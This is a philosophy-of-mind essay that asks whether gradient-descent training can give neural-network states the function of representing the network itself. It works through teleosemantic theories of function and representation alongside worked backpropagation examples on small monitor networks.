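# Can gradient-descent training give network states the function of representing the network itself?

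## Information, function and representation in a trained network

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which what an internal state represents depends on what the state is for, or on what the systems that make or use it are for. In the best-known versions, a state's purpose comes from its history. A brain state is for whatever earlier states of its kind did that led natural selection to keep them. Philosophers built these theories with animals in mind, but an artificial neural network also has a history that explains why its parts are as they are, because gradient descent adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. Can that history give a state inside the network the function of carrying information about the network itself?

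Suppose an image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a thousand labels, and one unit deep inside it is more active on pictures the classifier is about to get wrong. The unit stays near zero on a clear photograph of a panda, but it is very active on a panda half hidden by bamboo, which the classifier labels a skunk. An engineer who watched the unit could predict errors fairly well. Does the unit represent the classifier's chance of being wrong, or does its activity just rise and fall with that chance?

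The single unit is a simplification, but researchers have found signals of this kind spread over many units. Wu, Michel and Briot (2019), in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, measured how much each hidden unit contributed to a classifier's score and found different patterns behind its wrong and correct predictions. They trained a second, smaller classifier that used these patterns to detect errors. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a similar detector, which uses activations at five depths of the classifier ResNet-50 to predict whether its label will be wrong.

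Self-representational theories of consciousness hold that a state is conscious only if it represents itself, along with whatever else it represents. Anyone who combines such a theory with teleosemantics needs to know whether training can give a system's states the function of representing that system.

### Weights, activations and training

A network contains weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and only training changes them. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes a picture, and the next picture overwrites them. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

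The candidates for representations are activations, singly or in patterns. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) calls them "internal states", a term that leaves open whether they are representations. Training affects these states only by changing weights, so any history the error-tracking unit has comes through the weights that lead into and out of it.

The loss is the number that measures the network's error during training. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Gradient descent takes each weight *w* and asks how fast the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly. It then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

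*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in a single pass, using the chain rule to work backwards layer by layer from the loss at the output. The adjustment to a weight in an early layer therefore reflects its effect on the loss through everything downstream of it.

### Why correlation is too cheap

In the weakest sense of the word, a state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent: learning the one changes the probability of the other. Suppose that the classifier errs on 10% of all pictures but on 40% of those that make the unit run high. Then the unit carries information about the classifier's errors. Since those are facts about the very network that contains the unit, this is self-information, meaning information that a state of a network carries about that network.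 (Claude Shannon's theory of communication has a quantity with the same name and a different meaning, the improbability of an event. A fair die that lands on three has a Shannon self-information of about 2.6 bits, whatever the throw may or may not be evidence of.)

Baker and colleagues show that if carrying this sort of information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunshine. Causes would also represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Much of machine learning uses the word "represent" this way, and nothing is wrong with that, but it makes the answer to the question about the unit trivial.

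It also leaves open what the unit represents. The unit's activity correlates with error, but presumably also with clutter in the picture, a narrow gap between the two most probable labels, and how long a person would hesitate over the same picture. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple predictors separate from the model, on a language model's activations just before it began to answer a competition mathematics problem. The probes could rank the problems by how hard human students had found them (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and by how often the model itself would succeed (0.40 to 0.64). A predictor given only the words in the problem reached 0.25 to 0.47 on the model's success, so some of the signal was already in the wording. The activations thus correlate with facts about students, the model and the text. If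 the strongest correlation determined what they represent, they would represent how hard students found the problem, not how likely the model was to solve it.

Larger networks have more activations that correlate with outside properties, and some of these correlations are accidental. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size.

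Correlation also leaves no room for mistakes, a difficulty the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, and that Joan, who usually forms the belief "there's a cat" when she sees cats, forms it one evening on seeing a small fox. Since the fox caused the belief, the belief must have meant *cat or small fox* all along, and Joan was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the general point that every candidate error becomes a non-error simply by occurring. The same problem applies to the unit. If it is highly active on a picture that the classifier gets right, the correlation is a little weaker, but nothing counts as a false alarm.

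Finally, a state can carry information that the system never uses. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that write computer code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Linear probes predicted better than chance which of a model's attempts at a problem would pass the tests. The researchers then pushed one model's activations, while it wrote, along the direction that separated passing from failing attempts. Its success rate was 43.3% without a push, 38.8% with a push toward "passing", 29.8% with a push toward "failing" and 42.9% with pushes in random directions. The drop to 29.8% suggests that later layers are sensitive to this direction, but it is weak evidence that they treat it as a sign of correctness, since a push can spoil good code for many reasons. The information may be present but unused, or "simply along for the ride", in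 a phrase from *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*.

The error detectors for image classifiers fall short in the same way. In both, researchers took a classifier that was already trained and added the part that reads its activations and acts on them.

### What a heart is for

A network state correlates with many things, so saying that it represents one of them requires some reason to think it is *supposed* to track that one. Biology already has a notion of what things are supposed to do, which it calls function. The heart's function is to pump blood. The heart also regularly makes a thumping noise, which is useful to doctors, but making that noise is not its function.

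The etiological theory of function uses an item's history to distinguish its function from its accidental effects. Roughly, an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured items of that type. Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's founders, calls this its "proper function". Animals have hearts today because ancestral hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners to survive and breed. The noise hearts make did not contribute to this, so it is an accidental effect, however regular or useful it may be.

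It also accounts for how biologists use functions to explain why a thing exists. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which on the leading hypothesis exist because they deter biting flies. Deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and effects do not bring about their own causes, so the explanation refers to earlier zebras. Their stripes deterred flies, so they left more offspring than stripeless zebras, which is part of why there are striped zebras now.

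The etiological theory also aims to explain malfunction. It holds that a heart's function depends on history rather than on the heart's present condition, so a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping even though it fails to perform it. The main rival, the systemic theory associated with Robert Cummins, identifies a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. Etiological theorists object that a stopped heart makes no such contribution, so it would appear to have lost its function rather than failed to perform it. Some defenders of the systemic theory reply that biology can do without the notion of malfunction. That reply is harder to accept for anyone who wants to explain false representations in terms of unperformed functions.

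It is hard to say what sort of history confers a function. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a counterexample in which a man grips a live electric pole and the current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but that is not the grip's function, so a feedback loop is not enough to confer a function.

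Later theorists replaced Wright's looser "because" with selection. Karen Neander's 1991 definition, meant for physiology, requires that past items of the type contributed to their bearers' fitness, and that natural selection favoured the underlying genotype as a result. This definition excludes artificial networks because they have no genotype. Other versions count learning as a source of functions, and Garson and Nicholas Shea have each broadened the account further.

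### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics extends this idea from organs to signs. Its standard example is the frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Some state of the frog's visual system triggers the tongue. In the frog's natural surroundings, most of the things that produce this state are flies, and catching them feeds the frog.

If a lead pellet rolls past the frog, the same state occurs and the frog swallows the pellet. On a pure correlation account, the state meant *fly or pellet*, so no error occurred. A teleosemanticist can reply that frogs have this mechanism because it caught food in the past, and that pellets played no part in that history. The state therefore represents food, and on this occasion it does so falsely. The main attraction of the approach is that it allows for such errors. A state can have the function of corresponding to food and fail to do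 so, just as a heart can have the function of pumping and fail to pump.

Teleosemanticists disagree about where in the system to look for the function that fixes content. In Millikan's account, a representation stands between a producer, such as the frog's visual system, and a consumer, such as the machinery that aims and fires its tongue. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to benefit the frog's ancestors in the usual way, namely that there was food at that spot. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call means the situation in which that response helps the monkey survive, which is the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively.

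Neander's account starts from the mechanisms that produce the state. She argues that the frog's eye and brain are not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, and that is what the state represents. The state is therefore not in error when the frog snaps at the pellet, though the pellet does the frog no good. Her account still allows for error. When a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark, the state is false by Neander's standard too.

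Millikan replies that this kind of argument confuses the properties that cause a state with the properties it represents. An animal cannot see that something is nutritious, but it still needs to represent where food is. The two camps also differ less sharply than their labels suggest, since Millikan rejects the view that the producer makes no difference to content.

The choice matters a good deal for the classifier. A consumer-based theorist would look at the later layers, which receive the unit's activity, and ask what had to be true on the training examples where their response to that activity lowered the loss. This could well be a fact about the classifier, such as that its favoured label was probably wrong. A producer-based theorist would ask what the earlier layers came to respond to, which might be just clutter in the picture.

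### Dretske's recruitment account

Fred Dretske's version of teleosemantics fits learning systems best, because he holds that states get their functions through learning. He begins with indication, a strict form of information. A state indicates a condition if, given the state and certain fixed background conditions, the probability of the condition is one. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, but a representation can be wrong, so indication alone is not representation. A state represents a condition when it has acquired the *function* of indicating that condition.

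An internal state acquires the function of indicating something by recruitment. Stephen Stich summarises the process with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a lever sometimes delivers food. Some state C in the rat's brain already occurs whenever a feature F, such as a particular tone, is present, but at first C has no influence on the lever-pressing movement M. If presses deliver food only during the tone, conditioning makes C cause M because C indicates F. From then on, C has the function of indicating F, which makes it a representation, or even a simple belief.

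In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) breaks the account into three checkable conditions. Internal states of some type must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in those states, and it must learn this partly *because* of this correlation. Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets all three. After some training, one pattern of activation correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to give "panda" a high probability. The pattern has this effect because it correlates with pandas, since "weight combinations through which these patterns cause 'panda' outputs will tend to be preserved".

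Butlin offers this as an objection, because Dretske meant his conditions to pick out agents and AlexNet pursues no goals. The objection does not undermine the account as a theory of representation, and the account yields a first positive result: a state in a network trained by gradient descent can represent something in Dretske's sense. Dretske himself would have resisted this result. Butlin notes that he thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because he believed nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

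Dretske's conditions are harder to meet, but not obviously impossible to meet, when the unit is supposed to represent the classifier's own error rather than pandas in the outside world. Suppose a simpler classifier has only two labels, and that on a set of pictures its error unit is highly active and its favoured label is right 60% of the time. If it gives that label a probability of 0.95 on every picture, its average loss is about 1.23. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the average loss to about 0.67. A connection from the unit to the output that makes the network less confident whenever the unit is highly active would therefore reduce the loss, because the unit's activity correlates with error. If gradient descent built the connection for that reason, the unit would satisfy Dretske's conditions for representing a fact about the network. It would not satisfy them if training shaped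 its outgoing connections for some other reason, even though an engineer's probe could read the error off the unit equally well in both cases.

Dretske's account has well-known weaknesses. The demand for a probability of one is too strict for any real classifier, whose units are never perfect guides. Butlin quietly replaces it with correlation, and Millikan asks only that the correspondence held often enough to be of benefit. Dretske worried more about bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In their natural habitat, the pull of magnetic north leads them down, away from the oxygen that harms them. It is unclear whether the magnets have the function of indicating north or of indicating oxygen-free water, because the bacteria find that water by following north, and so selection favoured both at once. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to join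 correlation to function fails, though in a way that points toward a better theory.

For a network, the argument depends mainly on the word "because" in the last of Butlin's conditions, and on his remark that training tends to *preserve* the weights through which a useful correlation has its effect. But gradient descent adjusts every weight at every step, so it does not seem to keep some and discard others.

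## What a gradient step preserves and what it leaves alone

Gradient descent can change every weight at every step, but it leaves some weights unchanged. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) derives the rule for how far each weight moves in a small network with two hidden layers. The forward pass computes the activations layer by layer and ends in a prediction. The loss is half the squared difference between that prediction and a target, and the half is there only to cancel a 2 in the derivative.

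For a single weight *w*, the chain rule then gives

∂*L*/∂*w* = δ · *x*

Here *x* is the activation that arrives through the connection, and δ is the rate at which the loss changes when the receiving unit's input sum changes. For an output unit, δ comes directly from the prediction error. For a hidden unit, backpropagation multiplies the δ of each unit that receives its output by the connecting weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. The weight then changes by −η · δ · *x*.

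A weight therefore doesn't change if no signal passes through it, or if the unit it feeds has no path to the loss. The formula contains no term for what a unit carries information about. Even if a unit tracked the network's errors perfectly, gradient descent would never change the weights that feed it if the loss did not depend on that unit. Because activations don't persist after the input that produced them, training can preserve only a way of responding to inputs.

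### A monitor with two weights

Suppose a later unit *m*, the monitor, receives an earlier activation *a* through a weight *v*, so that *m* = *v*·*a*. A second weight *u* turns the monitor's activity into an output, *y* = *u*·*m*. The loss is *L* = ½(*y* − *a*)², so training pushes the network to predict one of its own activations.

The target needs a stop-gradient, which lets a value pass forward through a network but blocks the training signal from passing back. Without one, gradient descent could also lower the loss by changing *a* to match *y*, and a network in which *a* was always zero would predict itself perfectly. The stop-gradient blocks only the path through the target, so a training signal could still reach *a* through the monitor. To keep the example simple, suppose the weights that produce *a* are fixed.

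Let *a* = 2 and *u* = *v* = 0.5. The forward pass gives *m* = 1, *y* = 0.5 and *L* = ½(0.5 − 2)² = 1.125. Going backwards, the loss changes with *y* at the rate *y* − *a* = −1.5, and the chain rule gives

∂*L*/∂*u* = (*y* − *a*) · *m* = −1.5 × 1 = −1.5

∂*L*/∂*v* = (*y* − *a*) · *u* · *a* = −1.5 × 0.5 × 2 = −1.5

Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. A step of size 0.1 takes each weight to 0.65. The same *a* now gives *m* = 1.3, *y* = 0.845 and a loss of about 0.667. Two more steps reduce the loss to about 0.05, and the weights eventually settle at *u* = *v* = 1, where *y* equals *a* for any *a*.

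Training changed how the output depends on *m*, but it added no information to *m*. Anyone who knew *m* could find *a* by doubling *m* before the first step, or by dividing *m* by 0.65 after it.

### Removing the readout, and shuffling the signal

Two variations separate the presence of the information from its use. In one, the connection from *m* to *y* is missing. No path leads from *m* to the loss, so the gradient on *v* is zero at every step and *m* stays at 0.5*a* however long training lasts. It still identifies *a* exactly, and an engineer's probe would find as much about *a* there as in the trained monitor. (The connection has to be absent, not just zero. With *u* = 0 the gradient on *u* is −2, and training would start to build the readout at the first step.)

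The other variation keeps the readout and destroys the correlation. Here *v* is held at 0.5, and *a* is 2 on half of the examples and −2 on the other half. The monitor receives the *a* of another example chosen at random, while the target remains the *a* of the present one. Half of the time the two agree, and the gradient on *u* is −1.5, as before. The other half of the time they have opposite signs, so *y* is −0.5 when the target is 2, and the gradient is +2.5. The average gradient is +0.5, so a step of size 0.1 lowers *u* from 0.5 to 0.45. On average *u* loses a tenth of its value at each step, and after 50 steps it is below 0.003. With the true signal and the same *v*, it would have climbed to 2.

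For any signal with a mean of zero that is independent of the target, the average gradient on *u* is *u*·*v*²·E[*a*²], where E[*a*²] is the average of *a*². This has the same sign as *u*, so subtracting it always drives the readout toward zero. The mean has to be zero because otherwise the shuffled signal can still help predict the target. If *a* hovered around 2, a value from another example would be a decent guess, and training would keep a readout for it in place of a constant.

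With *t* for the target, one expression covers the true and the shuffled signal:

average gradient on *u* = *u*·E[*m*²] − E[*m*·*t*]

The first term always pulls the readout toward zero. Only the second term can build a readout, and for a signal with a mean of zero, it vanishes unless *m* and the target vary together. At least in a network of two weights, the readout grows because *m* correlates with *a*, and this is the "because" in Butlin's third condition.

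Whether a connection grew because of a correlation depends on a long run of gradient steps, so no single step shows it. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that gradient-based learning scores the system on individual examples. On half of its examples, the shuffled monitor gets exactly the same update as the intact one.

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, prove something more general for linear networks of any depth, which are networks whose units only add up their weighted inputs. Take an input that is uncorrelated with both the target and the useful inputs. Each step of gradient descent on the full dataset multiplies a first-layer weight on that input by

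1 − η · *k* · E[*x*²]

where *x* is the input and *k*, which is never negative, measures how strongly the later layers depend on the unit that receives it. If they ignore the unit, *k* is zero and the weight stays where it is for the rest of training, like the *v* of a monitor without a readout. If they depend on it, the useless weight shrinks, like the *u* of the shuffled monitor.

So gradient descent does keep some things and leave others alone, even though it adjusts everything it can reach. The difference shows when the weights are disturbed. If a disturbance lowers *u* from 1 to 0.9 in the trained monitor, the next gradient on *u* is −0.4, so the next step raises it. If a disturbance lowers *v* from 0.5 to 0.4 in the monitor without a readout, *v* stays at 0.4. Both weights had persisted until then, but training was holding only *u* in place. Whether this amounts to selection is a separate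 question.

### How close this comes to recruitment

In the example, the information was there before training, and training kept its use because of the correlation. Likewise, in Dretske's rat, the state that occurs with the tone exists first, and conditioning then gives it control over the lever press. Dretske distinguishes the cause that triggers a movement on one occasion from the structuring cause, which explains why the system is built so that this trigger has this effect. In the network, *m* triggers the output on each input, and the structuring cause is the history that strengthened *u*.

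The information comes first in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as it does in the two-weight example. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a transformer's weights are random, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states, and that any finite number of ordinary gradient steps preserves this. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six trained models, which found no two prompts with the same state. Because a network's weights and prompt together determine every activation, the final state of an untrained transformer already fixes, in principle, everything the network computed before it. A network therefore has self-information in the weak sense before it has learned anything.

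"In principle" matters here because later layers can only use what a few simple operations can extract. The two-weight monitor is also too simple in this respect. Suppose it also received an unrelated signal *b*, so that *m* = *v*·*a* + *w*·*b*. At first *m* would be a poor guide to *a*. The result of Beneventano and colleagues implies that training would shrink *w* as long as the output depended on *m*, making *m* a better guide. Gradient descent can therefore improve an indicator while recruiting it. Dretske assumes that the indicator already exists, but his account doesn't seem to rule this out. If a state came to track *a* more closely because doing so lowered the loss, the case for its having that function looks stronger than it would for a state that already tracked *a* before training.

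### What else persists in a real network

A monitor without any readout is hard to find in practice, because nearly every unit in a working network has some path to the output. Nearly every weight therefore gets some gradient on some examples. So the fact that training adjusted the weights around a unit is poor evidence that it did so because of the information the unit carries about the network.

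Useless signals can also survive in early layers after later layers have stopped using them. Beneventano and colleagues analyse simplified networks in which each input has its own separate chain of weights. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, learns to filter out the irrelevant inputs, but usually after the first layer. For a network with three layers and ten irrelevant inputs, they show that the chance of the first layer alone filtering out all ten is below 1 in 59,000. Most training uses small random batches instead, which adds noise that shrinks the useless weights further, and smaller batches strengthen this effect. In their experiments, both methods reached similar losses, but only small-batch training removed the useless inputs at the first layer.

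Weight decay puts a price on idle weights. At every step it shrinks each weight by a small fixed proportion, whatever the gradient is. In AdamW, the version of gradient descent that most language-model developers use, the update is

*w* ← (1 − ηλ) · *w* − η · (a smoothed and rescaled gradient)

and λ is typically 0.1, according to Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*. At an average learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that no gradient touches loses about 95% of its size over 100,000 steps.

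Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) ran into this by accident in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They had added vocabulary for Indian languages to an existing model and wanted to train only the new entries, so they set the gradient on the old ones to zero, but weight decay still applied to them. Over 8,000 iterations the old entries drifted by about 4%, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 71.5% to 34.0%, which is not far above guessing. The model still depended on those weights. In ordinary training, the gradient would have counteracted the decay once the shrinkage raised the loss.

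The monitor behaves the same way. With λ = 0.1 and plain gradient descent, *u*·*v* settles at about 0.975 in a monitor with a readout, while *v* shrinks toward zero in a monitor without one. This makes a weight's survival better evidence of its usefulness than it would be without decay. But even as *v* shrinks, *m* identifies *a* exactly for any nonzero *v*, until rounding errors swamp the signal.

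Many settings of the weights give the same loss. The monitor is perfect at *u* = *v* = 1 and also at *u* = 2 and *v* = 0.5. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe all the best solutions of two-layer linear networks and find that in most of them the hidden layer's activity can be almost arbitrary. To show that nonlinear networks have similar freedom, they took a network trained to classify handwritten digits and altered its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the training images did not change. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of what the hidden states carry. Weight decay reduces this freedom by favouring small weights, and Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks the solutions with the smallest weights pass on nothing that the task does not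 need.

A network's random initial weights also leave traces after training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One model with 1.2 billion weights gave the same token as its top prediction for 10.2% of the inputs, and a copy with different random weights favoured a different token. After training, a model's internal activations were still weakly correlated with those it had before training. The activations of a model trained from other initial weights were less correlated with them. There is no evidence that these traces helped either model predict text.

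Such traces can survive weight decay, even though it makes the direct contribution of the initial weights fade exponentially. The initial weights can also have a lasting effect through the updates, since each update depends on the weights at the time. Bergsma and colleagues note that their calculation ignores this dependence. If the monitor starts from *u* = *v* = −0.5 instead of 0.5, gradient descent takes it to *u* = *v* = −1. The output is just as accurate, and weight decay favors neither result, but *m* now falls when *a* rises. The output depends on *m* because *m* correlates with *a*, but the sign of that correlation comes from the random starting weights.

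## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

The strictest test comes from a definition that the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn proposed in 2001. They wanted one account to cover evolution, the immune system and animal learning. They defined selection as "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction", arranged so that the interaction makes some items replicate more than others.

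Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, applied this definition to human learning, relaxing it only to allow for rough copies. She concluded that many beliefs cannot get proper functions from the way people acquire them. A pigeon that pecks more and more often at a button that delivers food may be undergoing selection, with pecks as the items that multiply. But learning from a book that Paris is the capital of France is not selection, because the reader usually had no rival beliefs to eliminate.

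Kingsbury also describes rocks on a beach, some harder than others. Waves turn the soft ones to sand, so the rocks that remain are mostly hard. But rocks have no offspring, so no later rock is hard because hardness helped an earlier one. She concludes that this sorting is not selection and that a rock's hardness is not *for* anything.

### One network and no siblings

A network in training seems closer to a case of selection than the rocks do, because each version of it gives rise to the next. But even if these versions form a lineage, each has exactly one offspring, so none leaves more copies than another and replication is never differential. Kingsbury gives three necessary conditions for one thing to be a copy or descendant of another: the two must share properties, the earlier must cause the later to exist, and the later must have some of the shared properties because the earlier had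 them. The network after a gradient step meets all three with respect to the network before it. However, the food someone eats this week also meets them with respect to last week's food, which gave them the energy to find it, so meeting the conditions is not enough to make one thing a copy or descendant of another.

Training also lacks variants. In the monitor with two weights, the readout *u* started at 0.5 with a loss of 1.125. An engineer could have built and run two alternatives, one with *u* = 0.6 and a loss of 0.98 and another with *u* = 0.4 and a loss of 1.28, and kept the first. That would be a small round of variation and testing. Backpropagation instead finds the loss's slope of −1.5 by running only the existing network.

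Activations fit the definition even less well. The same weights produce each of the monitor's activations, so one activation doesn't produce the next. Kingsbury considers a similar worry about repeated occurrences of a belief, and compares them to red blood cells, which don't descend from one another just because the same bone marrow made them. She doesn't treat the worry as decisive. A mother's heart doesn't directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with functions. Still, she holds that anyone who calls a process selection must specify what reproduces in it, and for gradient descent there is no good candidate.

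### Retention without reproduction

Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of copying. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it either reproduce more than its rivals in a population or outlast them, which he calls differential retention.

His main example is the selection of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, after a few months most cells in its visual cortex respond only to the open eye, and they still do after the cover comes off. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps its cells that respond to both. The synapses that serve the open eye seem to drive out the others.

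Most defenders of the etiological theory accept that natural selection confers functions because it separates functions from accidents, explains why traits exist and makes sense of malfunction. Garson argues that the history of a retained synapse does the same. For example, a synapse may exist because it carried visual information to the rest of the brain, and that would still be its function if it stopped working. He concludes that anyone who accepts the theory for these reasons should count synapse selection as a source of functions, and he thinks the demand for copies is arbitrary. He acknowledges that the argument does not work against someone who accepts the theory for another reason, such as believing that it captures what evolutionary biologists mean by "function".

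Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, use the same idea to answer Kingsbury. They reject the possible reply that a successful synapse reproduces, since it can bring its cell the nourishment to grow more synapses. They compare this to a parent who gets so much joy from a first child that they have a second, which is still not a copy of the first.

If selection doesn't require copying, the rocks become a problem again, because hard rocks last longer. Garson replies that the rocks aren't a population, since how long one lasts makes no difference to the others. Karen Neander pointed out to him that the rocks might lie in a pile and grind one another down. Garson therefore borrows John Matthewson's measure of linkage, the share of all possible pairs whose members affect each other's prospects. Ten rocks in a pyramid make 45 pairs, of which 18 touch, so their linkage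 is 0.4. The synapses on a muscle fibre in a newborn rat have a linkage close to 1, because only one of them will survive. Garson suggests either counting a group as a population only if its linkage is above about 0.5, or treating being a population as a matter of degree.

This reply is not very convincing. Three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of 1, and their hardness still doesn't seem to be for anything. Garson and Papineau add that selection in the brain can be cumulative. When a nerve fibre from a zebrafish's eye wins a place in the fish's brain, it can send out new branches and compete again, whereas a rock that outlasts its neighbours develops nothing further. But they hesitate to require cumulative selection, because the dark wings of the peppered moth have the function of camouflage without any obvious cumulative history.

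### What could compete inside a network

The synapses in Garson's examples compete for the same target, and two weights can do the same. Suppose the output receives two monitors instead of one. The first, *m*₁, equals the activation *a*, and the second, *m*₂, equals half of *a*. The output is *y* = *u*₁·*m*₁ + *u*₂·*m*₂, its target is *a*, and both readouts start at zero. If *m*₂ were alone, its readout would grow to 2. With *m*₁ present, gradient descent stops at *u*₁ = 0.8 and *u*₂ = 0.4, so *m*₁ contributes four fifths of the output and *m*₂ one fifth. As each readout grows, it reduces the error that drives the other's growth.

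In this example, both monitors identify *a* exactly, so they carry the same information about it. *m*₁ gets the larger share of the readout because it is the larger signal, and the same change in its readout has twice the effect on the output. If *m*₂ had carried no information about *a*, training would have driven its readout to zero, as in the shuffled monitor.

The interactions may extend further in an artificial network than in a brain. Garson accepts that linkage across one region of the hippocampus would be only about 0.08, so he counts just the synapses on a shared target as a population. In an artificial network, all the weights that affect the output affect the same error, so changing one can alter the gradient on almost any other, though often only slightly.

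Retention is harder to find. The kitten's unused synapses disappear, but the weaker monitor keeps its readout of 0.4 however long training continues. Garson and Papineau seem to allow for such a case, since they say a group of synapses can gain a function by being "differentially strengthened" over another group. If strengthening is enough, the readout of *m*₁ qualifies, and perhaps that of *m*₂ does too, since it also grew from zero.

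Engineers can make gradient descent more like selection. If they add a penalty on the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, training drives *u*₂ to zero and leaves *m*₁ to perform the whole task. They can also prune the network, usually by deleting its smallest weights, so that some connections are removed and the rest literally survive.

The competitors here are different ways of responding to input that could do the same job, rather than individual weights. In the image classifier, a unit that tracks the network's errors and a unit that tracks clutter in the picture could compete to control the network's confidence.

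Selection among whole networks happens only when someone trains several and discards the worse ones. This process retains some members of a real population, but it can explain only the features that affected which networks were kept. If every candidate had the same error-tracking unit, the choice among them would not explain why the unit is there.

### Persistence through feedback

Nicholas Shea's account of function in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) doesn't require a population. Roughly, producing an outcome is a function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if producing it in the past led, through feedback, to the system continuing to produce it. That feedback can come from natural selection, from learning from the results of behaviour, or from the outcome's contribution to an organism's own survival.

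If training counts as learning, it can meet this condition much more easily. Even a single readout with no competitors can meet it, because the readout's effect on the loss causes training to restore the readout when something disturbs it. The function belongs first to the network's output, here an accurate prediction of *a*. The internal states then matter through their contribution to that prediction.

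Garson rejects theories on which feedback can confer functions without selection. One reason to reject them is that a man who cannot let go of a live electric pole keeps his grip because of its effects, yet the grip has no function. Shea's account excludes this case because the current neither helps the man survive nor teaches him to hold on. It excludes the rocks because they are neither organisms nor learners. These are the right answers, but the account reaches them by restricting which kinds of feedback count, and a critic could fairly ask what those kinds have in common.

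Garson's 2012 article *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* distinguished neural selection from neural construction, in which activity builds or strengthens connections without competition. One example is Hebb's rule, under which a connection grows stronger when the cells at its two ends are active together. In Garson's view, the rule by itself creates no new functions, because synapses don't compete under it. Garson and Papineau give a different reason, which is that a connection's effects don't influence its growth. When a dog learns that a bell precedes food, the connection between the two grows because the cells fired together, whatever the connection does. They still think the connection has a function, but one derived from the evolved mechanism that produced it.

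Gradient descent differs from Hebb's rule on this point. In the shuffled monitor, *m* and the output *y* always have the same sign, because *y* is *m* times a positive number. Hebb's rule would therefore keep strengthening the readout, even though the readout does nothing to reduce the error. Gradient descent weakens the readout almost to zero. It thus resembles construction in that no rival has to lose, but resembles selection in that a connection's effects determine what happens to it.

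### Selection and instruction

The difficulty can also be described using an older contrast in biology, between instruction and selection. In the 1940s, many immunologists thought that an antibody took its shape by folding around the foreign molecule as a template, a view known as the *instructional* theory. According to the *selectional* theory that replaced it, the body first makes a huge variety of antibodies and then multiplies those that happen to fit.

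Gradient descent looks like instruction, because each weight receives its own correction, with a sign and size that depend on its position in the network. In Garson and Papineau's account of reward learning in animals, by contrast, an unexpected reward makes cells in the midbrain release dopamine, which may act as a global signal that strengthens the synapses involved in the rewarded behaviour. Such a signal carries no separate correction for each synapse but strengthens whichever ones happened to be active when things went well, as in trial and error.

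The contrast is sharpest for a readout that starts at zero. Training starts to build it at the first step, as in the original monitor, even though it has not yet had any effect on the output. That step depends on the effect that a slightly larger weight *would* have, whereas an etiological theory explains functions by past effects.

From the second step on, the readout affects the output, and those effects enter into every later gradient. The readout begins through something like instruction and stays because of feedback. Evolution is similar, since a mutation has not yet helped any organism when it first appears. Some philosophers have argued that natural selection therefore explains only why traits are retained, never how they originate. Neander replied that this holds only for a single round of selection. An eye takes many rounds, and each improvement depends on earlier selection having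 made the previous stages common. Training is also cumulative, since each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

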